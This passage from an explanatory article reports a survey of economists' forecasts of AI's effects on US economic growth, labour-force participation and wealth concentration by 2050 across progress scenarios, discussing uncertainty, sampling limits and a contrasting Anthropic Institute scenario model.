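Forecasts for moderate progress fell between the overall forecasts and those for rapid progress. So every group expected that even AI that outperformed people at most tasks by 2030 would raise annual growth by only about one or two percentage points. That difference still compounds. Over 20 years, an economy that grows by 3.5% a year roughly doubles, while one that grows by 2.5% becomes 64% larger. If growth stayed for 20 years at the rates AI specialists forecast for the late 2040s, 5.3% with rapid progress and 3.0% otherwise, rapid progress would leave the economy about 56%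 larger.

The forecasts for work differ more visibly between scenarios. In 2025, 62.6% of American adults had a job or were looking for one. The economists' median forecasts for 2050 were 59.2% under slow progress, 57.0% under moderate progress and 55.0% under rapid progress, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. The share is expected to fall even under slow progress, partly because the population is ageing. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the decline under rapid progress, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. In that scenario, economists also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050.

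Economists explained their modest growth forecasts by pointing to the slow adoption of earlier technologies, an ageing population, possible infrastructure shortages and possible government responses. But they were very unsure. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median of their 10th percentile forecasts for growth in the late 2040s was 1.0%, and the median of their 90th percentile forecasts was 7.0%.

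Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Their evidence, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), is that only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts lies between the scenarios. The figure is small partly because economists think rapid progress is unlikely. For two scenarios with probabilities p and 1 − p and forecasts that differ by d, the difference adds p(1 − p)d² to the variance. If rapid progress has a probability of 14%, that is 0.12d². At 50%, it would be 0.25d², about twice as much, even if nobody changed their mind about what AI would do.

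The sample is another reason for caution about the growth figures. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting their answers made little difference. Machines have never surpassed people at most tasks, so nobody has a record of forecasting what happens afterward.

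Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) at the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to an AI company, modelled a far larger effect. In their most extreme scenario, GDP grows by 15% a year by 2030, more than four times the economists' median for rapid progress. This is a scenario, not a forecast, and in their modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Much of the gap with the economists probably comes from different assumptions about how quickly AI is adopted. The extreme scenario assumes that AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, while the economists could assume that firms would take years to use the same abilities.
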